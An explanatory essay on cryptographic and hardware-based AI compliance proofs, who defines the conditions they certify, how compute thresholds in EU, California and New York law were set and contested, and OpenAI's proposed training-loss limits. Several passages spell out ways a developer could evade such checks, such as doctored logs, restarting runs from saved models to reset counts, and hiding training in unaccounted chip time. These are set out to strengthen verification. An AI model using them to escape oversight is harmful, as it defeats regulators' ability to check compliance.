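# Who sets the criteria that AI compliance proofs certify, and whether this entrenches incumbents

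## What an AI compliance proof shows and what it takes as given

An AI compliance proof is evidence that an AI developer meets a stated condition, produced without revealing the model, data or code behind it. The evidence can come from cryptography or secure hardware. Researchers propose such proofs for national regulation and for agreements between rival states, because in both settings the party under inspection holds secrets that an inspector could leak or steal. The proof takes the condition as given. A legislature, a standards committee, a chip maker or the developer may have written it, and who passes depends on how it is worded.

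Proofs of age work the same way and are easier to picture. A gambling site needs to know only that a visitor is over 18. In the simplest version, the visitor's phone holds a birth date digitally signed by a passport office. The phone sends the site a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic proof that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The site learns that the signed date is at least 18 years ago, but the date stays on the phone. Lawmakers chose the threshold of 18, and the mathematics would guarantee the comparison equally well for 16 or 21.

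In the European Union's age app, an issuer checks whether the user is old enough, and the cryptography guarantees that an approved issuer vouched for the result. According to the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Solution*, a user proves their age once, with a passport, a national electronic identity, a banking app or a visit to a post office, and the app saves only the confirmation that the user is over the age threshold. The Commission's *How It Works* explains that the issuer checks the user's identity and signs an attribute such as "age_over_18: true", which a site accepts only if the issuer appears on a Trusted List that the Commission maintains. Member States decide which issuers to accredit, according to the Age Verification Providers Association, an industry body. The Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* supports several age thresholds. When the Commission declared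 the app ready in April 2026, no binding EU-wide minimum age yet existed, according to The Next Web's *The EU says its age verification app is ready* (2026).

### The statement and its parts

Every compliance proof has a prover, which must show that it complies, and a verifier, which checks the proof. For AI, the prover would usually be a developer, and the verifier would be a regulator, a customer or another country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how states could check each other's large-scale AI work, also treats governments as provers, since a state can constrain the companies on its territory.

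The prover's claim concerns a predicate: the exact yes-or-no condition, including its numbers, test sets and lists. A predicate takes two inputs. The public input *x* contains everything that both sides can see, such as today's date, the limit of 18 years and the passport office's public key. The secret witness *w* contains what the prover keeps back, here the birth date and the signature on it. The equation

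R(x, w) = 1

means that the condition R holds for that pair, and the prover claims to know some *w* that makes it true. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, who study zero-knowledge audits of AI systems, use the closely related form C(x, w) = y, where C is the computation rewritten as additions and multiplications. For an AI rule, *x* might hold a fingerprint of the training records and a limit T on training computation, and *w* the records themselves. R would return 1 if the records match the fingerprint and add up to less than T.

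Without the fingerprint, a prover could pick whatever records happened to pass. Cryptographers call it a commitment: a short string that fixes a model, log or dataset without revealing it. The prover cannot change the data afterwards, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain, though it can open the commitment at chosen positions and prove that the revealed values fit. One standard construction, the Pedersen commitment, hides a number *v* in

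C = vG + rH

where G and H are fixed public elements of a mathematical group and *r* is a random number. Because *r* is random, C gives away nothing about *v*. Finding a second value that yields the same C would mean solving the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers assume to be infeasible.

Commitments of this kind can also be added and subtracted, which makes threshold proofs possible. Given a public cap *T*, anyone can compute *TG* − *C*, which is a commitment to *T* − *v*. The prover then shows that this hidden difference lies between 0 and, say, 2³² − 1, and does the same for *v*. If *v* were above the cap, the difference would wrap around to a number far outside that range, and the proof would fail. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) implements this check for software agents in a trading scenario. One agent proves in a few milliseconds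 that a client's order is within the client's limit, without revealing the amount to the other agent.

Cryptographers want three properties from such a proof. Completeness means that an honest prover with a valid witness convinces the verifier, except with negligible probability. Soundness means that when no valid witness exists, a cheating prover fails, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that someone without the witness could have simulated everything the verifier saw, so the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. All three definitions take as given the relation R, which determines what counts as a valid witness. Suppose R returns 1 whenever a model used fewer than 10⁴⁰ operations in training. A proof of that condition could have all three properties and still be worthless to a regulator, because every training run to date is far below that limit.

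As a safeguard, Gopalakrishna's system has a governance team sign every predicate, because an agent that could define its own might register a loose check, such as a cap of 2³¹, and then comply with it. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching proofs to the actions of AI agents. The paper uses "specification gap" to mean the distance between the encoded condition and the safety, legal or ethical requirement behind it, and says that "it cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone". A survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, gives the example of a self-driving car. A trusted computer can guarantee that the car's stop-sign program ran as claimed on the camera's images, but whether that program matches what the passenger meant by stopping at stop signs is a separate matter of trust.

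A developer can also produce a valid proof about a doctored training log because, as Gopalakrishna stresses, the proof ties the condition to the committed value and not to the record the value came from. One remedy is for the source of the data to sign it. A developer that trains a model in secret produces no proof for it. Baker and colleagues therefore give the verifier two tasks, checking that declared uses of computing power comply and checking that no large undeclared uses exist.

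### Remote attestation

Secure hardware can also provide a compliance proof through remote attestation, in which a device signs a report of which software it is running and the verifier infers from the software how the device will behave. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, sets out the roles. The device collects and signs claims about its own state. An endorser vouches that devices of this type do so reliably. A reference value provider supplies the "known-good values" with which the verifier compares the claims, and the verifier's owner writes the policy for accepting or rejecting them. According to the IETF, the endorser and the reference value provider are both typically manufacturers, and one organisation may hold several roles.

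Verifying an attestation requires trusting more parties than verifying a zero-knowledge proof does. According to Xia and colleagues, a zero-knowledge proof rests on cryptographic assumptions and anyone can check it, while trusted hardware is fast but requires trust in the vendor and in the protected part of its chip.

Baker and colleagues describe two features, already present in some AI chips, that such checks could build on. Secure boot aims to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. The hardware vendor typically grants approval, though Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer that authority to a chosen verifier. Confidential Computing lets several parties give encrypted data to one agreed program and receive a signed result. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety evaluations.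 Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions.

In attestation, the list of accepted software and devices largely determines what passes, as the relation R does in a zero-knowledge proof. A developer whose chips are not on the list fails the check no matter how it behaves, and the company that makes the accepted chips may also supply the list.

### From a legal aim to a checkable predicate

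Laws state their aims in ordinary language, for example that nobody should release an AI model that gives serious help to people building weapons of mass destruction. Turning that aim into an R that a computer can evaluate requires at least six choices, and different people can make each of them.

"Serious help" can't be measured directly, so somebody has to pick a measurable stand-in. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for chips that can enforce rules on their own use. For the related aim of keeping AI under human control, it lists several stand-ins, including a ceiling on training computation, a maximum score on a capability test, a minimum score on a safety test, and limits on risky model architectures. Legislators or treaty negotiators can choose the stand-in themselves or leave the choice to an agency. Either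 way, the choice favours some developers over others. A ceiling on computation restricts those who train at the largest scale, while a ceiling on capability scores restricts anyone with a highly capable model, however little computation they used to train it. The rule also misses whatever the stand-in doesn't track. Baker and colleagues limit their own methods to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and they concede that a deployment may not need that scale to be dangerous.

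Some aims have no stand-in because they depend on judgement or experiment. A rule might require a panel of biologists to find a model's answers harmless, and the developer might want to keep those answers secret. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method can handle every check of this sort. It models the outside judgement as an oracle, a source that answers questions but whose inner workings the proof cannot describe.

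In one of the paper's examples, a company has a secret drug molecule that passes every laboratory test. To check this claim, the verifier must ask the laboratory about that molecule, which requires knowing its structure. If the verifier accepted the claim without asking, a fraudster could choose a molecule at random, invent passing results for it, and send equally convincing messages. The result holds even when both sides can compute for far longer than the original check takes. The proof assumes that the oracle, here the laboratory, gives random answers, so a private method for some particular kind of judgement remains possible.

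Chiesa and colleagues also offer a workaround in which the laboratory or physician digitally signs every answer, and the prover shows in zero knowledge that it holds signed answers that satisfy the rule. Everybody must then trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to guard its key, and the signer sees the questions. For the biologists' panel, the predicate would become "a panel whose key is on the list signed 'harmless'". The rule would still depend on human judgement, and people would argue instead about who sits on the panel. A regulator could also replace the panel with a fixed AI grader, whose computation a proof can cover, but the grader's mistakes would then become part of the rule.

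A compliance proof also takes as given a rule for counting or scoring. Somebody decides which operations count as training, which of several attempts at a test counts, and whether the average answer or the worst one matters. Fairness rules show why these choices matter. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system that can verify two measures of fairness without revealing the model or its data. Demographic parity holds when different groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate, and equalized odds holds when the model makes errors at the same rates for each group. If the groups differ in how often they repay loans, a useful lending model generally cannot meet both. A lender could give a sound proof of either one under a law that forbids "unfair bias". Regulators' technical staff, standards committees and benchmark designers can all make this choice, and the legal text may not show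 that anybody made it.

A legislature can write the threshold into law or delegate the choice. Baker and colleagues suggest setting conservative thresholds where nobody can target the harm precisely, and reviewing them periodically as understanding improves. Any threshold reduces a matter of degree to a yes or no, and privacy increases the loss of information. The chips that Petrie and colleagues propose could certify that a developer trained a model with less than X FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of computation) while hiding the actual figure. If ten developers had all stopped one per cent short of the limit, an inspector would notice from ordinary records but not from ten zero-knowledge proofs.

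Engineers must now turn the words into equations. In Gabbay's scheme a policy author fixes a logical formula, a compiler translates it into polynomial equations, the prover shows that it knows data satisfying them, and the receiver checks the proof with an approved key. Gabbay lets zero stand for true, the reverse of the convention R = 1. The claim that two numbers are equal becomes the square of their difference, which is zero only if they match. "And" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. The rule "the model is version a or version b, and the safety test returned 1" then reads

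(h − a)² · (h − b)² + (s − 1)² = 0

where *h* is the model's fingerprint and *s* the test result. An engineer who typed a plus sign in place of the dot would require the model to be both versions at once, and nobody could comply. Other slips would let the wrong models through. Neural networks add an approximation of their own, since the provers that Xia and colleagues measured convert a model's numbers to integers or fixed-point values first, and the proof then concerns the rounded model. The people who can make these choices are the engineers who write the proof software, and few legislators could read the result. Gabbay warns that a certificate does not establish that the compiler is free of bugs or that anyone governed the proof system's parameters correctly.

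Even a finished predicate relies on information kept outside it, such as which issuers may sign, which chips count as secure, which fingerprint belongs to the official test set, and which verification key is current. Whoever maintains this information can change who passes without changing the text of the law. In the European age verification scheme, a public authority maintains it. *Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app* (2026) announced criteria for providers of proof of age and a published list of those that meet the Commission's privacy and security standards. Under attestation, the list may come from a manufacturer. In both cases, a developer missing from the list can fully satisfy the law's aim and still fail the check.

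The last choice is who may change all of this later. Petrie and colleagues would put a small "guarantee processor" next to each AI chip in a tamper-proof case to enforce a set of rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could have the power to write and update the rules. The processor could block the chip unless it received regular firmware updates, for example every three months, and the interval would be adjustable. Petrie and colleagues count being able to update the rules as a merit because the rules could keep pace with the technology. Some revision is hard to avoid because, as Baker and colleagues note, violations become easier to commit as chips and algorithms improve. But the devices may end up enforcing a different predicate from the one a legislature approved two years earlier. Where a mechanism can enforce rules as well as check them, Baker and colleagues would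 require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Verifying a rule and choosing a good one

Baker and colleagues treat the quality of a rule as separate from its verification. Drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews, they conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent layers, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, if research on the technical layers makes significant progress. Much of this system would be the same whatever the rule. Once a verifier has established which models, data and code a developer used, it can run the tests the parties agreed on.

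Baker and colleagues leave open which tests to agree on, and describe this as an important unsolved problem. A verifier might know for certain that a model used fewer than X operations, or scored below Y on a risk evaluation, but somebody would still have to work out whether X and Y address the policy concern. Conversely, even a perfect set of evaluations is no help to an inspector who cannot run them confidentially or does not know that a model exists. Baker and colleagues suggest that technical experts, policymakers and affected groups work on the rules together, but they do not say which organisations should carry out the verification. Their optimism about verification is therefore no reason for optimism about the rules, since infrastructure that can certify any measurable condition can also certify one drafted by those who benefit from it.

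### What developers can prove today

Existing zero-knowledge systems certify narrower properties than any of the aims above. Xia and colleagues sort these properties into three classes. A proof of inference shows that a committed model produced a given output from a given input. Several systems do this for language models, and the largest model in Xia and colleagues' comparison, Gemma 4, has 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). A proof of fine-tuning shows that each update to an existing model ran on the committed data and weights. Systems for fine-tuning proofs have handled models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, though proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it.

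The remaining class covers audits of training. In one system, a developer proves that a committed model reaches a claimed objective value on inputs the auditor picks, without proving every training step. Another proves that training followed a privacy procedure that limits the influence of each individual's data and adds noise, so far for models of up to about 11 million parameters. Scaramuzza and colleagues also describe a tool for checking training data for copyright violations, which its makers ran on image-recognition and recommendation models. These surveys include no zero-knowledge proof for the full training of a frontier model. The proposals for verifying claims about total training computation rely on hardware, and Baker and colleagues expect that evaders could get around the chip-based layers until research on them advances.

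The framework of Scaramuzza and colleagues produces evidence about well-defined computations, such as whether an approved model produced a given result from approved data. Human auditors then assess that evidence against the law. No system proves that a model is "safe" or that a company is "compliant". Scaramuzza and colleagues recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which cars ran differently under test conditions than on the road. A cryptographic proof of the test readings would have been valid, but it would not have shown how the cars ran on the road.

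### Capture and entrenchment

The people who write the predicate may have an interest in who passes. An incumbent is a developer or state that already leads, and an entrant is one trying to catch up or enter. Regulatory capture happens when an industry, by its own action, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A company that helps write a test because nobody else understands the subject has influenced the rule, but has captured it only if the rule now serves the company at the public's expense. Entrenchment is a lasting advantage that comes from the rules rather than from better products.

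Capture and entrenchment can occur separately. A regulator with no industry contact might require proofs that only large firms can afford, and so entrench them by accident. An industry might also win a weak rule that is equally easy for every firm to meet, which would harm the public without changing competition. Showing capture requires tracing who pressed for which choice and what the public would have gained from another, while showing entrenchment requires comparing the rule's costs for incumbents and entrants and checking whether any advantage lasts. For example, a compute threshold that covers only the largest training runs burdens incumbents and spares entrants, even if the incumbents proposed it.

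## Compute thresholds

The most common condition in frontier AI law is a compute threshold, under which a developer takes on extra duties once training a model has used more than a set number of operations. A developer below the threshold would prove the claim

c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ ≤ T

where each *f* is the number of operations in one job, such as a training run or a round of fine-tuning, each *c* is 1 if the job counts towards the model and 0 if it does not, and T is the legal limit. Legislators argue in public about T. The *c* values get much less attention, though they can decide who is covered.

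In a treaty, a proof of this claim would show that a state had stayed below a ceiling. In current laws, T marks where extra duties begin, so a developer that proves the claim shows that those duties do not apply to it. This gives developers a reason to keep the counted total low.

### What a proof of the total needs

The arithmetic is easy. The developer publishes a Pedersen commitment to each *f*, anyone can add up the commitments that count toward the limit, and a range proof then shows that T minus the hidden total is not negative. A limit of 10²⁶ operations is too big for the 32-bit range described earlier, but in units of 10¹⁸ operations it becomes 10⁸, which fits.

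It is harder to make sure that the list of jobs is accurate. A proof can be valid even if the log was doctored, so the chips themselves would have to measure and sign the counts. The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose could do this because it would read everything that passes in and out of its chip. Developers often continue training from a saved model, so each record must also include the fingerprints of the model the job started from and the model it produced. Otherwise a developer could stop a run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, save the model, and start a "new" run from the saved copy with the count back at zero.

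The list must also be complete. Showing this takes compute accounting: explaining what a data centre's chips did over a period in enough detail that no hidden training run could fit into the remainder. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip in 16-bit arithmetic. In 90 days it can perform at most

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ = 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

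If signed records account for 7.0 × 10²⁵ of the 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations at one site in one quarter, the remaining 0.8 × 10²⁵ is too small for a hidden run above 10²⁵. But the remainders from two such sites, or from two successive quarters, add up to 1.6 × 10²⁵, so the accounting has to combine all sites and periods. An H100 also performs about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so the same spare chip time at a single site could hide 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 8-bit.

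Honest records also leave some rated capacity unexplained, because chips rarely reach their rated speed. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov considers utilisation rates between 0.3 and 0.7 for chips that serve Claude models to users. At a rate of 0.4, the records would explain only 40 per cent of rated capacity, and a verifier could not tell slow honest work from fast work that left time for a secret run. The verifier would do better to account for chip time and check that the declared jobs needed the time claimed for them, for example by re-running a random sample.

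Petrie and colleagues suggest that their devices could certify that nobody has ever trained a model above some compute limit on a given set of chips. The devices could also block any computation above a limit unless there is a current licence for it. Neither feature would apply to chips outside the scheme. They are confident that some version of the devices is feasible, but expect that early ones may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

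### What counts towards the total

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of text, counts toward the compute threshold under every rule. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to the results, now uses a large share of some developers' computation. California's SB 53 counts it too. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), adds "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to the original training run. The list leaves out the trial runs that developers use to choose a training recipe.

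It also leaves out synthetic data, meaning text that one model generates for training another. A developer could argue that generating data is not training. A regulator could answer that the law only says what the total "shall include", so other items may count too. Recital 111 of the European Union's AI Act counts synthetic data generation alongside pretraining and fine-tuning, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 take the same approach.

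Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data makes the proof harder. A chip does the same kind of work to generate training text as to answer a customer, so a verifier must find out whether the text was used for training. The developer would have to commit to its models' outputs as well as its training set, and prove which outputs the set contains.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies another company's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁶. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by how much computing power that person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that a firm making a small change to another company's large model does not count as one. Because the definition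 includes intended use, a record of past computation cannot settle whether a developer is covered. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

The unit of compute is also a choice. SB 53 counts integer and floating-point operations alike, whatever their precision. According to Nesov, Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so a developer using 8-bit arithmetic could report more than four times as many operations as one using 16-bit arithmetic on identical chips for the same time.

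### The thresholds in force and who argued for them

The EU has the lowest threshold. Article 51 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, regardless of the developer's revenue. Since 2 August 2025, developers of such models have had extra duties, which include evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. A developer may argue that its model does not carry systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may amend the threshold without new legislation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU can also designate smaller models directly.

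American bills often use higher thresholds, which CSIS traces to Executive Order 14110. President Biden's October 2023 order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. SB 1047, a bill by Californian state senator Scott Wiener, combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a training cost above $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security because smaller specialised models might prove equally dangerous.

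Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the 10²⁶ threshold and replaced the cost test with a revenue test. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Every developer above the threshold must publish a basic report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer", defined as one that together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

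The revenue figure was negotiated. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists amendments made "to address opposition concerns". One raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. Others removed from the bill models below the compute threshold and the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, three other business associations opposed it unless amended, and Anthropic supported it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee presents the amendments as one package, so it is hard to link any of them to a particular company.

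New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a compute cost above $100 million. The bill also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs, if their compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

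In 2025, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a cutoff of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The new compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and the new revenue threshold is five times the 2025 example. OpenAI published a proposal eight days before Anthropic's framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for setting out preemption, the overriding of state laws, in much more detail than its threshold definitions.

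### An invented example

Suppose developer A uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining, 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic data. That totals 9 × 10²⁵ without the synthetic data and 1.2 × 10²⁶ with it. Developer B uses 3 × 10²⁶ and start-up C uses 2 × 10²⁵ under either count. A earns $2 billion a year from AI and B earns $20 billion. C earns $30 million and spends $60 million on research.

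| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁶, synthetic data left out | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Above 10²⁶, synthetic data counted | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Above 10²⁵ | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Above 10²⁵, plus Anthropic's revenue or research test | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

Whether A is covered at 10²⁶ operations depends on the counting rule. If compute used to generate synthetic data doesn't count, A could generate ten times as much data and stay below the threshold. If it does count, A might buy the data from a supplier, and the operations would then appear in the supplier's records instead of A's. To close that gap, a regulator would have to require A's proof to include the supplier's signed totals.

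How the size test measures a company also matters. SB 53 uses the gross revenue of the whole corporate group, so a supermarket chain with a large AI laboratory would be a large developer once it passed 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's proposal uses revenue from AI, and would leave the chain out unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with no sales and a research budget of $1.2 billion would count as large under Anthropic's test but not under California's. If A's revenue were only $200 million and its research spending modest, it would still owe the basic reports under SB 53, with synthetic data counted, but would owe nothing under Anthropic's proposal.

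### Anthropic's disclosure and the dispute over 10²⁵

For most of the debate over these thresholds, legislators have had no official figures for the models they would cover, because the leading laboratories keep their training compute secret. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities. backslashN reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

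The statement covers only most models, and Nesov thinks the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. It still surprised people who follow training runs closely. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations, and halved the estimated chip use after the disclosure. This suggests that outsiders' estimates are a poor substitute for a measured total.

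According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models on its own, because much of the recent progress has come from better algorithms. McCandlish said the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. SB 53 requires incident reports only for models above the threshold and encourages them for the rest. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it backed SB 53, and has argued for 10²⁵ since June.

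David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower threshold. Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill that, according to Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), would replace state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On 17 October, Sacks wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", but added that some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. On 30 November, Sacks argued that 10²⁵ FLOP is far below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models, and that established laboratories can absorb the costs more easily than small firms, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

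McCandlish's figures, published four days later, undercut part of this. If frontier models used less than 10²⁶, they were less than ten times above 10²⁵, not a hundred times. But Sacks's point about small firms does not depend on that gap, since C in the example trains at 2 × 10²⁵ however much compute the leaders use.

### Testing the two capture stories

California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations leaves most of this year's Claude models outside its definition of a frontier model, which fits the suspicion that leading companies favour a high threshold because it exempts their models. The threshold's history is weaker evidence for that suspicion. The figure came from the White House in 2023, and it became too high partly because algorithms improved, without any company having to ask for a change. Nesov guesses that this year's improvements are worth about a threefold increase in compute, so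 a model that once needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations would now need 10²⁶. Anthropic, which benefits most visibly from the high threshold, has asked legislators to lower it.

Industry influence is easier to see in who may change the threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the bill's scope by regulation. After the amendments, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. A threshold that only a new law can change will go out of date sooner, and while it is out of date, it benefits the developers with the most efficient training. That amendment addressed the concerns of the bill's opponents, whereas Anthropic supported the bill. The higher revenue test, by contrast, relieved companies earning between $100 million and $500 million, which are more likely to be entrants than leaders.

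Sacks suspects the opposite, that a low threshold lets incumbents burden their smaller rivals. A threshold of 10²⁵ with no other test would do that to C, and the EU's presumption has no revenue test to prevent it. But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* repeats that the rules should apply only to companies that meet the revenue or research test. A federal bill with that test would exempt C until it grew large, and one without it would deserve Sacks's criticism. How much the duties would cost a small firm is a separate question for the evidence on compliance costs.

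McCandlish replied that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so more of its models would fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, while rivals' models above 10²⁶ are already covered. The argument holds if Anthropic does train more efficiently, but McCandlish conceded that Anthropic cannot see other developers' figures. Rivals could settle the question with the proofs described above, by showing how many of their models fall between the two thresholds without revealing any exact total.

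Even then, the number of newly covered models is a poor measure of the burden. If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic already needs a risk framework, staff and reporting procedures for them under SB 53, and could extend these to more models at less cost than starting from nothing. A rival that had just passed $500 million in revenue with a model trained on 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have to build all of it at once. The lower threshold could cover more of Anthropic's models and still cost that rival more in proportion to its size. This supports phasing the duties in, but it is only a weak reason to keep a threshold that misses frontier models.

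A lower threshold is also harder to verify. In the accounting example, each site left 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations unexplained per quarter. Twelve of these unexplained amounts total less than 10²⁶, but two exceed 10²⁵. backslashN worries that efficient training could weaken international agreements that rely on checking compute, since a hidden project would need fewer chips than the agreements' designers assumed.

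SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, including the compute threshold. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and aim for definitions that someone other than the developer can verify. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public input until 1 June 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, which would make the compute threshold less important. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work with the legislature on them from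 January.

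## Limits based on training loss

A limit can also apply to how capable a model is instead of how much computation went into it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits based partly on training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls as models improve, so a limit on capability would set a minimum loss, such as "no model may have a loss below 0.80".

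### Loss and perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text S of N tokens is

L(S) = −(1/N) · [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(t_N)]

where each *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum in place of the perfect score of 0, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers keep S out of the training data, since a model that had memorised S would score well on it without being good at predicting anything else.

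Predicting text well takes more than grammar. For example, working out what a program does helps predict its next line. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) treats prediction as equivalent to compression, because a good predictor can store likely text in fewer bits, and argues that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with the same loss performed alike on downstream tasks even when their sizes and amounts of training data differed. This supports measuring loss instead of compute.

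### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has used its own internal code as the test text. In a discussion of GPT-4.5 quoted in the online notes *GPT 4.5*, an OpenAI speaker called this codebase "a very good held out" because the company knows it is not public.

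Pachocki published the resulting values for the first time. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, from which OpenAI began building models that reason step by step. Recent models are below 0.8. Soon after OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, its staff began to see solutions to long-open mathematics problems one after another. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know which, and he thinks a similar leap in AI research is conceivable from 2027.

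*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the one-paragraph proposal in full. Developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross the first one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then set the next limit. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should sit or when it should start. Competing laboratories would also check each other's safety claims.

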